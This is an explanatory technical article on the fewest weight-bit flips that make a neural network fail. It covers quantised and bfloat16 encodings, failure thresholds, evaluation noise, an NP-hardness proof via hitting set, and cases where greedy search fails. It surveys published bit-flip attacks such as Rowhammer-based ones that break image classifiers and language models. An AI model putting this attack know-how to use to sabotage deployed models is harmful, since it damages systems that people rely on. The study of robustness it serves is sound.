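# Finding the fewest weight-bit flips that make a neural network fail, and why exact search is intractable

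## Weights as bits, and the search problem stated

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. It does this by multiplying and adding the input's numbers with many other numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which a computer then stores in memory as bits, each a 0 or a 1. A bit flip changes one stored bit to the other value. Most flips have no visible effect on the network's answers, but a few do great damage, and a handful of well-chosen flips can reduce an accurate classifier to guessing.

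The smallest number of weight-bit flips that makes a network fail would be a natural measure of its robustness to memory errors. This number is hard to find because even a mid-sized image classifier has tens of millions of weight bits, and the damage from several flips together is not the sum of the damage from each.

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta counted 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors in 54 days of training its Llama 3 language model. People can also flip bits on purpose through the Rowhammer effect, which is electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes a demonstration on a graphics processor in which one flip in a weight's exponent could sharply cut a model's accuracy.

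### How memory holds a weight

Many deployed networks use quantised weights, which are integers of a few bits, commonly eight, in place of the fractional numbers that training produced. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, take the largest weight in a layer, divide it by 127 to get a step size Δw, and store every weight in the layer as the nearest whole number of steps. Eight bits, b₇ down to b₀, encode that whole number in two's complement, the usual computer format for signed integers:

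integer = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

Only b₇ counts negatively, so it also determines the sign. The integer +5 is 00000101. Flipping b₇ gives 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123. Flipping b₆ instead gives 69, and flipping b₀ gives 4. If the largest weight in the layer is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and these flips change a weight of 0.05 to −1.23, 0.69 or 0.04. The first two are serious errors for a weight that small, but the integer always stays between −128 and 127, so no flip can push a weight much beyond the layer's original largest weight.

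Floating-point formats have no such ceiling. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for training and running large models, one bit s gives the sign, eight bits e give an exponent and seven bits m give a fraction, and the value is

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

where 1.m is a binary number from 1 up to, but not including, 2. Ko and colleagues work out what each kind of flip does. Flipping the sign bit turns x into −x. Flipping a fraction bit changes x by at most half its size. Flipping exponent bit number p, counting from zero, multiplies or divides x by 2 to the power 2^p, and for the top exponent bit that factor is 2^128. The value 0.5 becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38.

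Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 does far more harm than flipping it from 1 to 0, because the first enlarges the weight and the second shrinks it towards zero. Every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit enlarges the weight or, for weights between 1 and 2, produces infinity or "not a number". *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the worst error as growing like 2^B in an integer of B bits and like 2^(2^E) in a floating-point number with E exponent bits.

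How much a flipped bit reduces accuracy depends on its position. Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate values of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, confining the flips to one bit position at a time. Sign and fraction flips had little effect until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong. When the flips were confined to the top exponent bit, accuracy fell to near-random in 10 trials out of 100 at an average of 1.5 flips per trial, and in one trial out of 100 at an average of 0.15.

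A "quantised" network usually contains both integers and high-precision numbers. A stored integer z represents the value s(z − z₀), where s is a scale and z₀ is an offset called the zero point (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*). The scheme of Rakin and colleagues sets z₀ to 0. One scale may apply to a whole tensor (a block of weights handled as one array), a single channel of it, or a short run of integers. Besides the scales, inference software keeps some small tensors at high precision, such as the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. These hold very few bits, since 8-bit tensors account for up to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the image classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested. But flips in them do more damage. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, one random flip in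 a high-precision tensor reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median reduction from one random flip in a quantised tensor was zero.

### Two ways to state the search

Khalil and Hoque (2025), in *FlipLLM*, write the problem in the form that the rest of the discussion will use. Let W be the weights of a model M, and let B(W) be the addressable bits, meaning the stored weight bits that the search is allowed to flip. A flip set I is any selection of bits from B(W), |I| is the number of bits in it, and M_I is the model after all of them have flipped together. The problem is then:

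minimise |I| over I ⊆ B(W), subject to acc(M_I, D) ≤ τ

Here acc is the accuracy on D, the evaluation set of test examples, and τ is the failure threshold, the accuracy at or below which the model counts as having failed. A flip set that solves the problem is a minimum flip set. Khalil and Hoque introduce the formula in words as a search for a minimal set that "maximizes performance degradation", but these two goals can conflict, since a larger set may do more damage. In the formula, accuracy only has to fall to τ, and further damage doesn't make a flip set better.

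Rakin and colleagues had stated it the other way round in 2019. They fix the number of flips and ask for the most damage:

maximise loss(B̂) − loss(B), subject to Hamming distance(B̂, B) ≤ N

B is the string of original weight bits and B̂ is the altered string. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and training reduces it. The Hamming distance between B and B̂ is the number of positions at which they differ, which equals |I|. This distance can be smaller than the number of flips a search makes, because flipping a bit twice restores it. In one trial, the search made 23 flips and ended at a distance of 21.

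Earlier work on adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err, has the same two problems. *AttackBench* (2024) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which do the most harm within a given size of change, from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that works. Solving the fixed-budget problem repeatedly can solve the minimum-norm problem. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes an earlier method that attacks within a budget and keeps lowering it.

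Bit flips come in whole numbers, so we can try each set size in turn. Let a(k) be the lowest accuracy that any set of at most k addressable flips can produce. We compute a(1), a(2), and so on, stopping at the first k for which a(k) ≤ τ. That k is the size of the minimum flip set, because no smaller set brings accuracy down to τ.

The whole curve a(k) holds more information than the point where it crosses τ. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting such curves for adversarial inputs, since the model that is more robust at one budget may be less robust at another. They also point out that a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest successful change and leaves the distance to the true minimum unknown. The same limit applies directly to bit flips.

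The counting argument depends on a(k), which concerns accuracy, whereas the 2019 form maximises loss. The flip set that gives the highest loss may not give the lowest accuracy. Suppose the evaluation set has ten examples and the loss is the usual cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. One flip set leaves nine examples untouched, with losses near zero, and makes the model misclassify the tenth with a loss of 50. The average loss is about 5 and accuracy is 90%. Another set of the same size makes the model narrowly wrong on all ten, giving the right class a probability of 0.4. The average loss is about 0.92 and accuracy is zero. A search that maximises loss picks the first set and misses the complete failure caused by the second.

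The loss that Rakin and colleagues use differs from accuracy in two other ways. They compute the loss on a small random sample, 128 or 256 images by default, but measure accuracy on the full test set. They also compute the loss against the undamaged network's answers instead of the true labels, so a flip that corrected one of the network's mistakes would count as damage.

Even a perfect solution of the 2019 problem can therefore give only an upper bound on the minimum number of flips. If the loss-maximising set of five flips brings accuracy down to τ, the minimum is at most five, but if it does not, some other set of five or fewer may still do so.

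### Which bits are addressable

Researchers differ in which bits they include in B(W). It may contain every stored weight bit. Khalil and Hoque include only the most significant bit of each weight, which leaves one candidate in eight when the weights are 8-bit integers. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) includes all eight bits, but only in the large weight matrices of a language model's linear layers. It excludes the scales, the normalisation parameters and the embeddings (the table that turns words into vectors). *DeepHammer* (2020) includes only the bits that can be flipped in the required direction on a particular memory chip.

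Shrinking B(W) can raise the minimum number of flips but never lower it, because every flip set available in the smaller collection is also available in the larger one. A failing set found among the most significant bits is still a failing set when all bits are allowed, so an upper bound for the restricted problem also holds for the full one. Lower bounds don't carry over, because even if no three flips of most significant bits cause failure, three flips that include other bits might.

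Restricting which bits can be flipped can greatly change what a search finds. *DeepHammer* reports that 20 flips were enough for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, when the search could pick any bit. When the list of flippable memory cells was cut to a hundredth, the search lowered accuracy only to 15.75%, short of the 10% target, and at a thousandth it failed. The search was not exhaustive, so these results do not rule out a set of flips that would have worked.

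Abumandour and colleagues broke a ResNet-18 with a median of four random bit flips in its high-precision tensors. The smallest number of flips found by searching only the 8-bit weights may therefore be well above the minimum for the whole model.

Khalil and Hoque justify restricting the search to most significant bits by calling a flip of that bit the worst-case numerical perturbation. In an 8-bit integer, this flip does cause the largest change, 128 steps, but it can only lower zero and positive weights and raise negative ones. If breaking a network requires raising a weight that is already positive, the best available flip is b₆, worth 64 steps, and a search confined to most significant bits never tries it.

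### Minimum and irreducible sets

Authors often describe the sets they find as "minimal", which can mean two things. A minimum flip set causes failure, and no smaller set of addressable bits does. An irreducible flip set causes failure but stops doing so if any one of its bits is left out. Research on explaining classifiers has the same ambiguity, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) illustrates it with the formula x₁ or (x₂ and x₃). Applied to bit flips, the formula describes a network that fails if bit 1 flips, or if bits 2 and 3 both flip. The set {2, 3} is irreducible, since neither flip causes failure without the other, but the minimum set is {1}.

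Irreducible sets take little computation to find. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure for explanations, which also applies to bit flips. It starts from a set that works, tries leaving out each element in turn, and permanently drops the element if the rest still works. For a set of 50 flips, this takes 50 measurements of accuracy. Because the procedure never examines the millions of bits outside the set, it can miss a completely different and much smaller set that may exist elsewhere in the network.

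Adding a flip to a set that makes the network fail can make it work again, because two errors may offset each other, whereas adding a feature to a sufficient explanation always leaves it sufficient. Suppose a network fails when either of two internal sums shifts by 10 or more. Flip a shifts the first sum by +10 and the second by +4. Flips b and c each shift the first by −2 and the second by +4. All three together shift the second sum by 12, so the network fails. Any two of them leave both shifts below 10, so the set {a, b, c} is irreducible, and a search that removes one flip at a time would stop there even though a alone is enough. It is unclear how often real networks behave like this, but *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) found that flips chosen for their individual effect can conflict when made together.

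### Why a search is needed

Testing a flip means changing the bit and running the network on the evaluation set, which is too slow to repeat for tens of millions of bits. Most searches therefore rank the bits first by a proxy score, a quick estimate of the damage. The most common ingredient of that score is the gradient. For each weight, the gradient gives a slope, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases slightly. Backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. Multiplying a slope by the change that a flip would make estimates the effect on the loss. If the slope is −0.5 and flipping b₇ lowers the weight by 1.28, the estimated rise is 0.64. Rakin and colleagues get the same information by treating each bit as if it could vary continuously. The slope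 for bit bᵢ is then the slope for the weight times Δw·2ⁱ, with a minus sign for b₇. A flip looks harmful only if it changes a bit with a positive slope from 0 to 1 or a bit with a negative slope from 1 to 0. These estimates can be badly off, above all for exponent bits, because a slope describes small changes near the present value and a flip is a jump.

Random flips are nearly enough to make a network with floating-point weights fail, so there is little need to search for the best bits. Rakin and colleagues report that a floating-point ResNet-18 broke down after a single flip of the top exponent bit in a randomly chosen weight.

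Random flips seldom do much damage when the weights are quantised. Liu and Chen ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, and in each flipped about three bits in every ten thousand at random. Only 26 trials pushed the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, above 100, and most left it near normal. When they traced representative collapses, they found single flips that could reproduce the failure alone, so quantised weights do contain very damaging bits, but random choice seldom hits them. *DeepHammer* reports that 100 random flips lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-20 by less than one point. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits among the 93,516,096 weight bits of an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points, whereas 13 flips chosen by their search reduced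 the same network to chance.

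## What counts as failure: the accuracy threshold

The number of flips needed to make a network fail depends on the failure threshold τ, so two flip counts are comparable only if their thresholds are comparable. Researchers set τ very differently. Some count a network as broken once it has lost a tenth of its accuracy, others only once it does no better than guessing. Work on language models often uses a measure other than accuracy.

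### Chance level for image classifiers

Rakin and colleagues set the threshold just above chance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, and they count the flips needed to bring accuracy below 11%. On ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%, their threshold is 0.2%. The small margin lets them count a network as failed when it assigns every image to the same class. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each class, so such a network scores exactly 10% and would never fall below a threshold of 10%.

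Bit-flip attacks aim for chance accuracy rather than zero because one set of flips has to work for all images. An attacker who alters the inputs instead can tailor a change to each image and bring accuracy to 0%. Rakin and colleagues conclude that a successful bit-flip attack leaves the network producing random outputs. But flips can also push accuracy below chance. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* reports an experiment on a network of 50,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. Flipping the 35 individually most damaging bits together left about 3% of the original accuracy, well under the 10% expected from guessing. A score that low means that the network still tells digits apart to some extent but mislabels them.

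### Relative accuracy drop

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measure damage against the accuracy that the network started with:

relative accuracy drop = (A₀ − A) / A₀

A₀ is the accuracy before the flips and A is the accuracy after them. If a network counts as failed when its accuracy drops by more than a fixed share r of A₀, the threshold is τ = (1 − r)·A₀. Hong and colleagues use r = 0.1. One of their digit classifiers, LeNet5, starts at 98.81%, so it counts as damaged below 88.9%, even though it is still usable at that accuracy.

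This low threshold partly explains their estimate that 40–50% of the weights in a floating-point network contain at least one bit whose flip alone causes failure. How much the threshold matters depends on the network. In LeNet5, the share falls from 47% to about 40% when r rises from 0.1 to 0.5. In three of their five ImageNet networks, it stays near 50% even at r = 0.8, so almost every weight there that can cause a noticeable drop in accuracy can also cause a severe one.

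Average accuracy can also hide a failure confined to one class. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 92% of the images in each class, and a flip makes it misclassify every truck but leaves its accuracy on the other classes unchanged. Overall accuracy falls to 82.8%, a relative drop of exactly 0.1, which does not exceed the cut-off. Hong and colleagues also record the accuracy of each class, which would reveal the failure.

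*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) uses the same formula for the accuracy drop after k flips. It also combines the drops at different values of k into a single number, so that the result does not depend on one flip count.

Relative drops are hard to compare between tests because the drop that brings a model to chance level differs from test to test. The last two rows below use MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects and has four options per question.

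| Network and test | Starting accuracy | Chance | Relative drop at chance | Accuracy at a drop of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, handwritten digits | 98.71% | about 10% | 0.90 | 49.4% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.50% | 0.1% | 0.999 | 34.8% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 64.1% | 25% | 0.61 | 32.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 47.1% | 25% | 0.47 | 23.6% |

The two MMLU baselines come from Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They tested 64 separate single-bit flips in each model, choosing the bits with the method from *AttentionBreaker* (Das and colleagues, 2025). On Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 flips caused a relative drop of at least 0.5, and on Llama-2-7B only one did. Llama-2-7B's apparent sturdiness may come partly from its lower starting score, because guessing would give it a relative drop of only 0.47, below the 0.5 cut-off,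 compared with 0.61 for Mistral-7B.

### Why broken language models score below chance

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) counts a language model as failed when its accuracy falls below chance, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2, a test of labelling sentences as positive or negative. Most of the accuracies it reports after flipping bits are exactly 0%, and Das and colleagues likewise report a fall from 67.3% to 0%. These scores are much lower than blind guessing would give because of how the test is marked.

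A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Exact-match scoring, which Guo and colleagues use, compares the text the model produces with the reference answer. Another common method for multiple-choice questions takes the most probable of the four option letters as the model's answer. Suppose the right answer is C, and a damaged model assigns 97% to a line break, 0.9% to C, 0.4% to A, 0.2% to B and 0.1% to D. The model is wrong under exact match because it outputs a line break, but right under the second method because C is the most probable letter. If the damage makes the output unrelated to the question and no longer a letter, accuracy is 0% under exact match and about 25% under the second method.

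A score near zero therefore shows that the model has stopped giving valid answers. Guo and colleagues wrongly describe this as degradation to a "near-random guess". A model that scores 0.2% on MMLU gets two questions in a thousand right, while random guessing would get about 250. To score that low while still answering A, B, C or D, the model would need almost perfect information about the right answers to avoid them so reliably. On SST-2, a model that gave only valid answers and scored 0% would be a perfect classifier with its two labels swapped.

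Wang and colleagues measured 64 flips in Llama-2-7B, and 60 of them made the model's top choice something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. Exact-match scoring would give those 60 damaged models at most 10% accuracy. Yet 63 of the 64 kept accuracy between about 24% and 42%, so the accuracy measure must compare only the four letters rather than the whole vocabulary.

A difference in marking probably also explains an odd result in *SBFA*. Guo and colleagues tried flips they had found on MMLU on other tests. Accuracy fell to 0% on SST-2 and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but only to 32% and 41% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They ran ARC-Easy in a public evaluation harness that normally counts the option the model rates most likely as its answer.

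The marking method also changes the search problem. Under exact match, a flip that spoils only the format of the answers counts as complete failure, so the minimum flip set may be smaller than under likeliest-option marking. With likeliest-option marking and a threshold of 25%, a model reduced to guessing among four options has an expected score equal to the threshold. On 100 questions, it would score below 25% in about 46% of samples.

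### Perplexity and loss

Liu and Chen count a language model as failed when its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, exceeds 100. Perplexity comes from the probabilities p₁ to p_T that the model gives to the T tokens that actually follow in the text:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T )

A model that always spread its probability evenly over 100 tokens would have a perplexity of 100. Damage raises perplexity, so under this measure a flip set must raise perplexity above a limit instead of lowering accuracy to τ.

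Liu and Chen set the threshold at a perplexity of 100 because all eight models they tested score below that when undamaged. They also publish the continuous values so that their conclusions don't depend on the threshold alone. Some models start much closer to the threshold than others. OPT-125M starts at 25.17 and fails after a fourfold rise, while Llama-2-7B starts at 5.18 and has to rise nineteenfold. The threshold doesn't suit every model, since Wang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 178 on WikiText-2 in an undamaged model that handles both images and text. Wang and colleagues also report 8.43 rather than 5.18 for the undamaged Llama-2-7B, probably because they split the text differently.

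Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, count a model as failed when its perplexity rises tenfold from its starting value, rather than when it crosses a fixed limit. They disable neurons, the network's internal units, rather than flip bits, but their search for the smallest damaging set has the same form as the search for the fewest bit flips.

A cut-off on the loss can be equivalent to a perplexity limit, because the perplexity of a text is e raised to the average loss per token. A loss of 8, for example, corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,981. If the loss covers only the answer letters of a multiple-choice test, a loss of 8 means that the model typically gives the right letter a probability of about 0.0003. If the model's answer is taken to be the most likely of the four letters, its accuracy could still be perfect, as long as the other three letters had even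 lower probabilities. A search that stops on loss must therefore measure accuracy separately to establish failure in terms of τ.

### How the minimum moves with τ

A flip set that lowers accuracy to 11% also meets a threshold of 50%. Raising the threshold τ therefore keeps every flip set that already qualified and may add others, so the minimum number of flips can only fall or stay the same. Suppose the best single flip leaves a network with 70% accuracy, the best two leave 31%, the best three 12% and the best four 10%. The minimum is then one flip at τ = 75%, two at 50%, three at 15% and four at 11%. At τ = 5%, four flips are not enough, and perhaps no number would be.

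Upper bounds carry over from a strict threshold to a looser one. If four flips lower accuracy to 11%, the minimum for 50% is at most four. Lower bounds carry over from a looser threshold to a stricter one, so a proof that no single flip lowers accuracy to 50% also shows that no single flip lowers it to 11%.

The choice of threshold matters less when a model collapses suddenly. In one example from Qin and colleagues, a model answering a question about the capital of France gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron disabled, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. Disabling five neurons in Llama-3-8B raised its perplexity from 10.9 to 1.48 million, so a hundredfold limit would probably have given the same neuron count as the tenfold one. By contrast, disabling 23 neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model raised its perplexity from 61 to 1,280, a factor of 21, so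 a hundredfold limit would probably have required disabling more.

The threshold at which a search stops may differ from the one used to report the flip count. Rakin and colleagues run their search until accuracy reaches its lowest point or the search completes a preset number of rounds, then report the number of flips at which accuracy dropped past 11%. This count is still valid because the run has already passed that point. Guo and colleagues stop when accuracy falls below chance level, but they report the number of flips at the lowest accuracy observed or at the point where the program stopped. These counts are the same when there is only one flip. Otherwise, the count needs to be read together with the accuracy beside it. For example, their comparison table lists two flips for an earlier method on Llama-3-8B with an SST-2 accuracy of 88%, so the run ended after two flips without making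 the model fail.

### The evaluation set

Accuracy on a limited number of examples is only an estimate, and the number of examples varies widely between papers. Guo and colleagues use 200 examples to compute gradients and 100 to measure accuracy. Liu and Chen use 400 MMLU questions from four subjects and 100 questions from each of two other tests, with 95% confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues use 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 per subject. Rakin and colleagues use the full test sets, which have 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for ImageNet.

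Suppose a damaged model's true accuracy is 30%, so it has not failed at a threshold of 25%. On 100 questions it gets 30 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. It scores 25 or fewer about one time in six, and strictly fewer than 25, as Guo and colleagues require, about one time in nine. With 400 questions, the chance of scoring 25% or less is about one in 64, and with 1,140 it is about one in 10,000.

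Searching for the lowest score makes the error worse. In each round, Guo and colleagues measure 100 candidate flips on 100 examples and keep the one with the lowest accuracy, and they report the best of three runs. The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be below the true accuracy of the model that produced it. Their counts of critical bits, which include every single flip that brings the score below the threshold, are open to the same error when scores are close to the threshold. A score of 0% leaves little doubt that accuracy is far below 25%, because a model with a true accuracy of 5% would get all 100 examples wrong only about once in 170 samples.

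The sample used to choose flips seems to matter less. Rakin and colleagues tried samples of 16 to 256 images on ResNet-18. The search did best with 128 images, followed by 32, 256, 64 and 16, so there was no trend except that the smallest sample did worst.

A relative drop can mislead unless both accuracies are measured on the same examples. Hong and colleagues tested their larger networks on a tenth of the validation images. The undamaged ResNet50 scored 69.76% on that sample and 76.13% on the full set. That gap is roughly ten times the standard error for 5,000 images, so something besides random sampling must have differed. Comparing the sample score with the full-set score would give a relative drop of 0.08 before any bits were flipped, and the cut-off is only 0.1.

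### Damage that accuracy does not register

Wang and colleagues conclude that the drop in accuracy alone does not describe a flip's effect. In Llama-2-7B, 61 of the 64 flips chosen with Das and colleagues' method raised perplexity above 1,000, although nearly all of them left accuracy between 24% and 42%. Of the 64 flips they chose with Rakin and colleagues' method, at least 14 made the model repeat one answer for more than half of the questions, with a relative accuracy drop below 0.1.

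Other failures may hardly affect accuracy. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes flips that keep a language model from ending its answers, which makes the output up to 87 times as long while largely preserving its meaning. *TFL* (2026) describes flips that change chosen outputs while limiting the harm to general ability. The search for the smallest flip set can cover such failures if the constraint changes, for instance to require an average output at least ten times the normal length. The minimum number of flips may then be quite different from the minimum for accuracy in the same network.

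## Why the smallest set cannot be found by exact search

Testing every single flip, then every pair, and so on would be certain to find a minimum flip set, but the number of sets grows too fast. There are about N^k / k! ways to choose k bits out of N when k is small, which gives:

13 of 93 million bits: (9.3 × 10^7)^13 / 13! ≈ (3.9 × 10^103) / (6.2 × 10^9) ≈ 6 × 10^93

5 of 64 billion bits: (6.4 × 10^10)^5 / 5! ≈ (1.07 × 10^54) / 120 ≈ 9 × 10^51

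Rakin and colleagues found 13 bit flips that reduce an 8-bit ResNet-18, which has 93 million weight bits, to chance accuracy. Proving by exhaustive search that no set of 12 flips would do the same would require testing about 9 × 10^86 sets.

The 64 billion bits belong to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights stored at 8 bits each. Khalil and Hoque found five bits in it that break the model when flipped. They put the number of possible five-bit sets at about 10^48, which is too low by a factor of about 9,000. Their search flips only the most significant bit of each weight, and counting only those bits gives 8 billion candidates and about 3 × 10^47 sets of five. They use the 10^48 figure to argue that random flipping could never succeed. But one divided by the number of sets is the chance of hitting one particular set in a single draw, and nobody knows how many other sets of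 five would also break the model.

Testing only single flips is much more manageable. At one second per test, the 64 billion single flips in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 2,000 years on one machine, or a year on 2,000 machines. That is a lot of computation, but the number of tests grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Testing all 2 × 10^21 pairs is infeasible, since it would take one machine 65 trillion years.

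### Why a large count is not enough

These counts make it infeasible to test every set, but they don't by themselves rule out a faster exact method. Suppose each flip lowered accuracy by its own fixed amount, regardless of which other flips were made. Then we could measure each flip once, sort the flips by damage, and apply them from most to least damaging until accuracy reached τ. For ResNet-18, this would find a true minimum flip set with 93 million tests, even though there would still be 6 × 10^93 possible 13-bit sets.

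Khalil and Hoque call the problem "computationally intractable to solve exactly" because the set of addressable bits is discrete and high-dimensional. The problem is intractable, but those two properties don't prove it. If each flip did a fixed amount of damage and the total were the sum of those amounts, the problem would be just as discrete and high-dimensional but easy to solve exactly.

Finding minimum flip sets is hard because of the way flips interact. We can prove this with a reduction, which means showing that any fast method for finding minimum flip sets would also solve a problem already known to be hard.

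### A reduction from hitting set

In the hitting set problem, we are given groups that may overlap, and we want the smallest set of elements that includes at least one from each group. For example, if the groups are committees, the task is to invite as few people as possible while including a member of every committee.

Any such puzzle can be turned into a neural network with a single neuron. The neuron has one weight for each element and no added constant. Each weight is an 8-bit two's complement integer set to 0, and every weight bit is addressable. The neuron outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is strictly positive and −1 otherwise.

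The evaluation set has one example for each group. The example's inputs are 1 for the elements in the group and 0 for all others, so only the weights of that group contribute to the sum. The correct label for every example is −1. The undamaged network computes a sum of 0 on every example and outputs −1, so its accuracy is 100%. We set τ to 0, so the network fails only when it misclassifies every example.

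Suppose a set of elements hits every group. Flipping b₀ in each of their weights changes those weights from 0 to 1. Every example then uses at least one weight of 1 and no negative weight, so every sum is positive and every answer is wrong. The minimum number of flips is therefore at most the size of the smallest hitting set.

Suppose that some flip set brings accuracy to zero. Every example then has a positive sum, so it must use at least one positive weight. The weights that became positive therefore hit every group. Each started at 0 and needed at least one flip of its own, so they cannot outnumber the flips. The smallest hitting set is therefore no larger than the minimum flip set, and the two sizes are equal.

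Flipping a weight's sign bit, b₇, does not help, because it can only lower the sums of the examples that use that weight. The flip changes the weight from 0 to −128, and the other seven bits can add back at most 127, so the weight stays negative.

Real thresholds are above 0, so we add blank examples, whose inputs are all 0. Each gives a sum of 0 whatever the weights are, so no flip can make the network misclassify it. If τ is 10% and there are 90 groups, we add ten blanks, and accuracy falls to 10% only if the network misclassifies all 90 of the other examples. For other thresholds, the number of blanks is roughly τ/(1 − τ) times the number of groups, rounded so that one more correct answer would lift accuracy above τ.

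### What follows from the reduction

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size. The question "Are k flips enough?" is in NP because we can check a proposed set of k flips by making them and running the network on the evaluation set. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that hitting set is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. By the construction above, the flip problem is NP-complete too. An algorithm that finds the minimum flip set of every network in polynomial time can therefore exist only if P = NP, that is, if every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP.

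Approximating the smallest set closely is also hard. Hitting set is equivalent to set cover, in which each weight covers the examples that use it and the aim is to cover all the examples with the fewest weights. In *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, Dinur and Steurer (2013) proved that approximating set cover to within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n is NP-hard for every ε > 0, where n is the number of things to cover. Earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions. According to *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021), Dinur and Steurer removed the last unproved conjecture from the argument.

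If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time search can guarantee a flip set within (1 − ε) ln n times the minimum on every network, where n is the number of examples the flips have to break. The theorem describes how this factor grows with n and doesn't give an exact value for any one test set, but for the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, ln n is about 9.2. The best guarantee for a polynomial-time search can therefore allow a flip set much larger than the minimum.

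The small size of known flip sets probably does not make exact search tractable. Testing every set of k bits takes about N^k / k! tests. An algorithm that needed only 2^k × N tests would be practical for k = 13, taking about 8 × 10^11 tests on ResNet-18. Problems that can be solved in time equal to some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of the input size are called fixed-parameter tractable. Downey and Fellows's 1999 book *Parameterized Complexity* lists hitting set as W[2]-hard in k, so it has no such algorithm unless a hierarchy of complexity classes collapses in a way that most researchers think unlikely. The reduction leaves k unchanged, so the same holds for bit flips.

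Exact search can be feasible when every group is small. If no example used more than three weights, a search could pick any example that the network still gets right, try flipping each of its weights in turn, and repeat. Finding 13 flips would take at most 3^13, or about 1.6 million, branches. Ordinary image classifiers don't meet this condition because each image uses nearly all the weights.

### Two cases where greedy search fails

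At each step, a greedy search commits to the single flip that does the most damage. Consider a one-neuron network of the kind just described, with six examples and three weights. Flip A makes the network misclassify examples 1 to 3, flip B makes it misclassify examples 4 to 6, and flip C makes it misclassify examples 2 to 5. The smallest set of flips that brings accuracy to zero is {A, B}.

Greedy search starts with C, because it breaks four examples and each of the others breaks only three. Examples 1 and 6 are still correct, and no single flip breaks both, so the search must add both A and B. It ends with three flips when two would suffice. In this case, C can simply be dropped afterwards, because A and B alone break all six examples.

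Removing flips one at a time from a greedy solution doesn't always produce the smallest set. Suppose 14 examples are arranged in two rows of seven. One flip breaks the whole top row and another breaks the whole bottom row, so the minimum is two. Three more flips break columns: the first breaks the four leftmost columns (eight examples), the next breaks two more columns (four examples), and the last breaks the remaining column (two examples). Greedy search picks all three column flips, because at each step a column flip breaks more unbroken examples than a row flip does: eight against seven, then four against three, then two against one. Each column flip breaks examples that the other two don't, so none can be removed without leaving some examples unbroken.

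The gap between the greedy result and the minimum grows with the number of examples. Each added block of columns, twice as wide as the largest so far, makes greedy search use one more flip, while two flips remain enough. With 16,382 examples, greedy search returns an irreducible set of 13 flips, although the minimum is two.

Greedy search makes progress in these examples, but in other cases it can find no flip that helps. One example is a network whose hidden neuron adds two weights, u and v, subtracts 100, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. This rule, called ReLU, is very common in neural networks. A final neuron multiplies the hidden neuron's output by a third weight, equal to 1, and outputs +1 if the product is positive and −1 otherwise. Both u and v start at 0, every example has the label −1, and the constant 100 is not addressable.

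Flipping b₆ in either u or v raises the hidden sum from −100 to −36, so the hidden neuron still outputs 0 and the network's output doesn't change. Flipping both raises the sum to 28, and the network then misclassifies every example. The three weights have 24 bits in total. No single flip changes the output on any example, and exactly one of the 276 possible pairs does.

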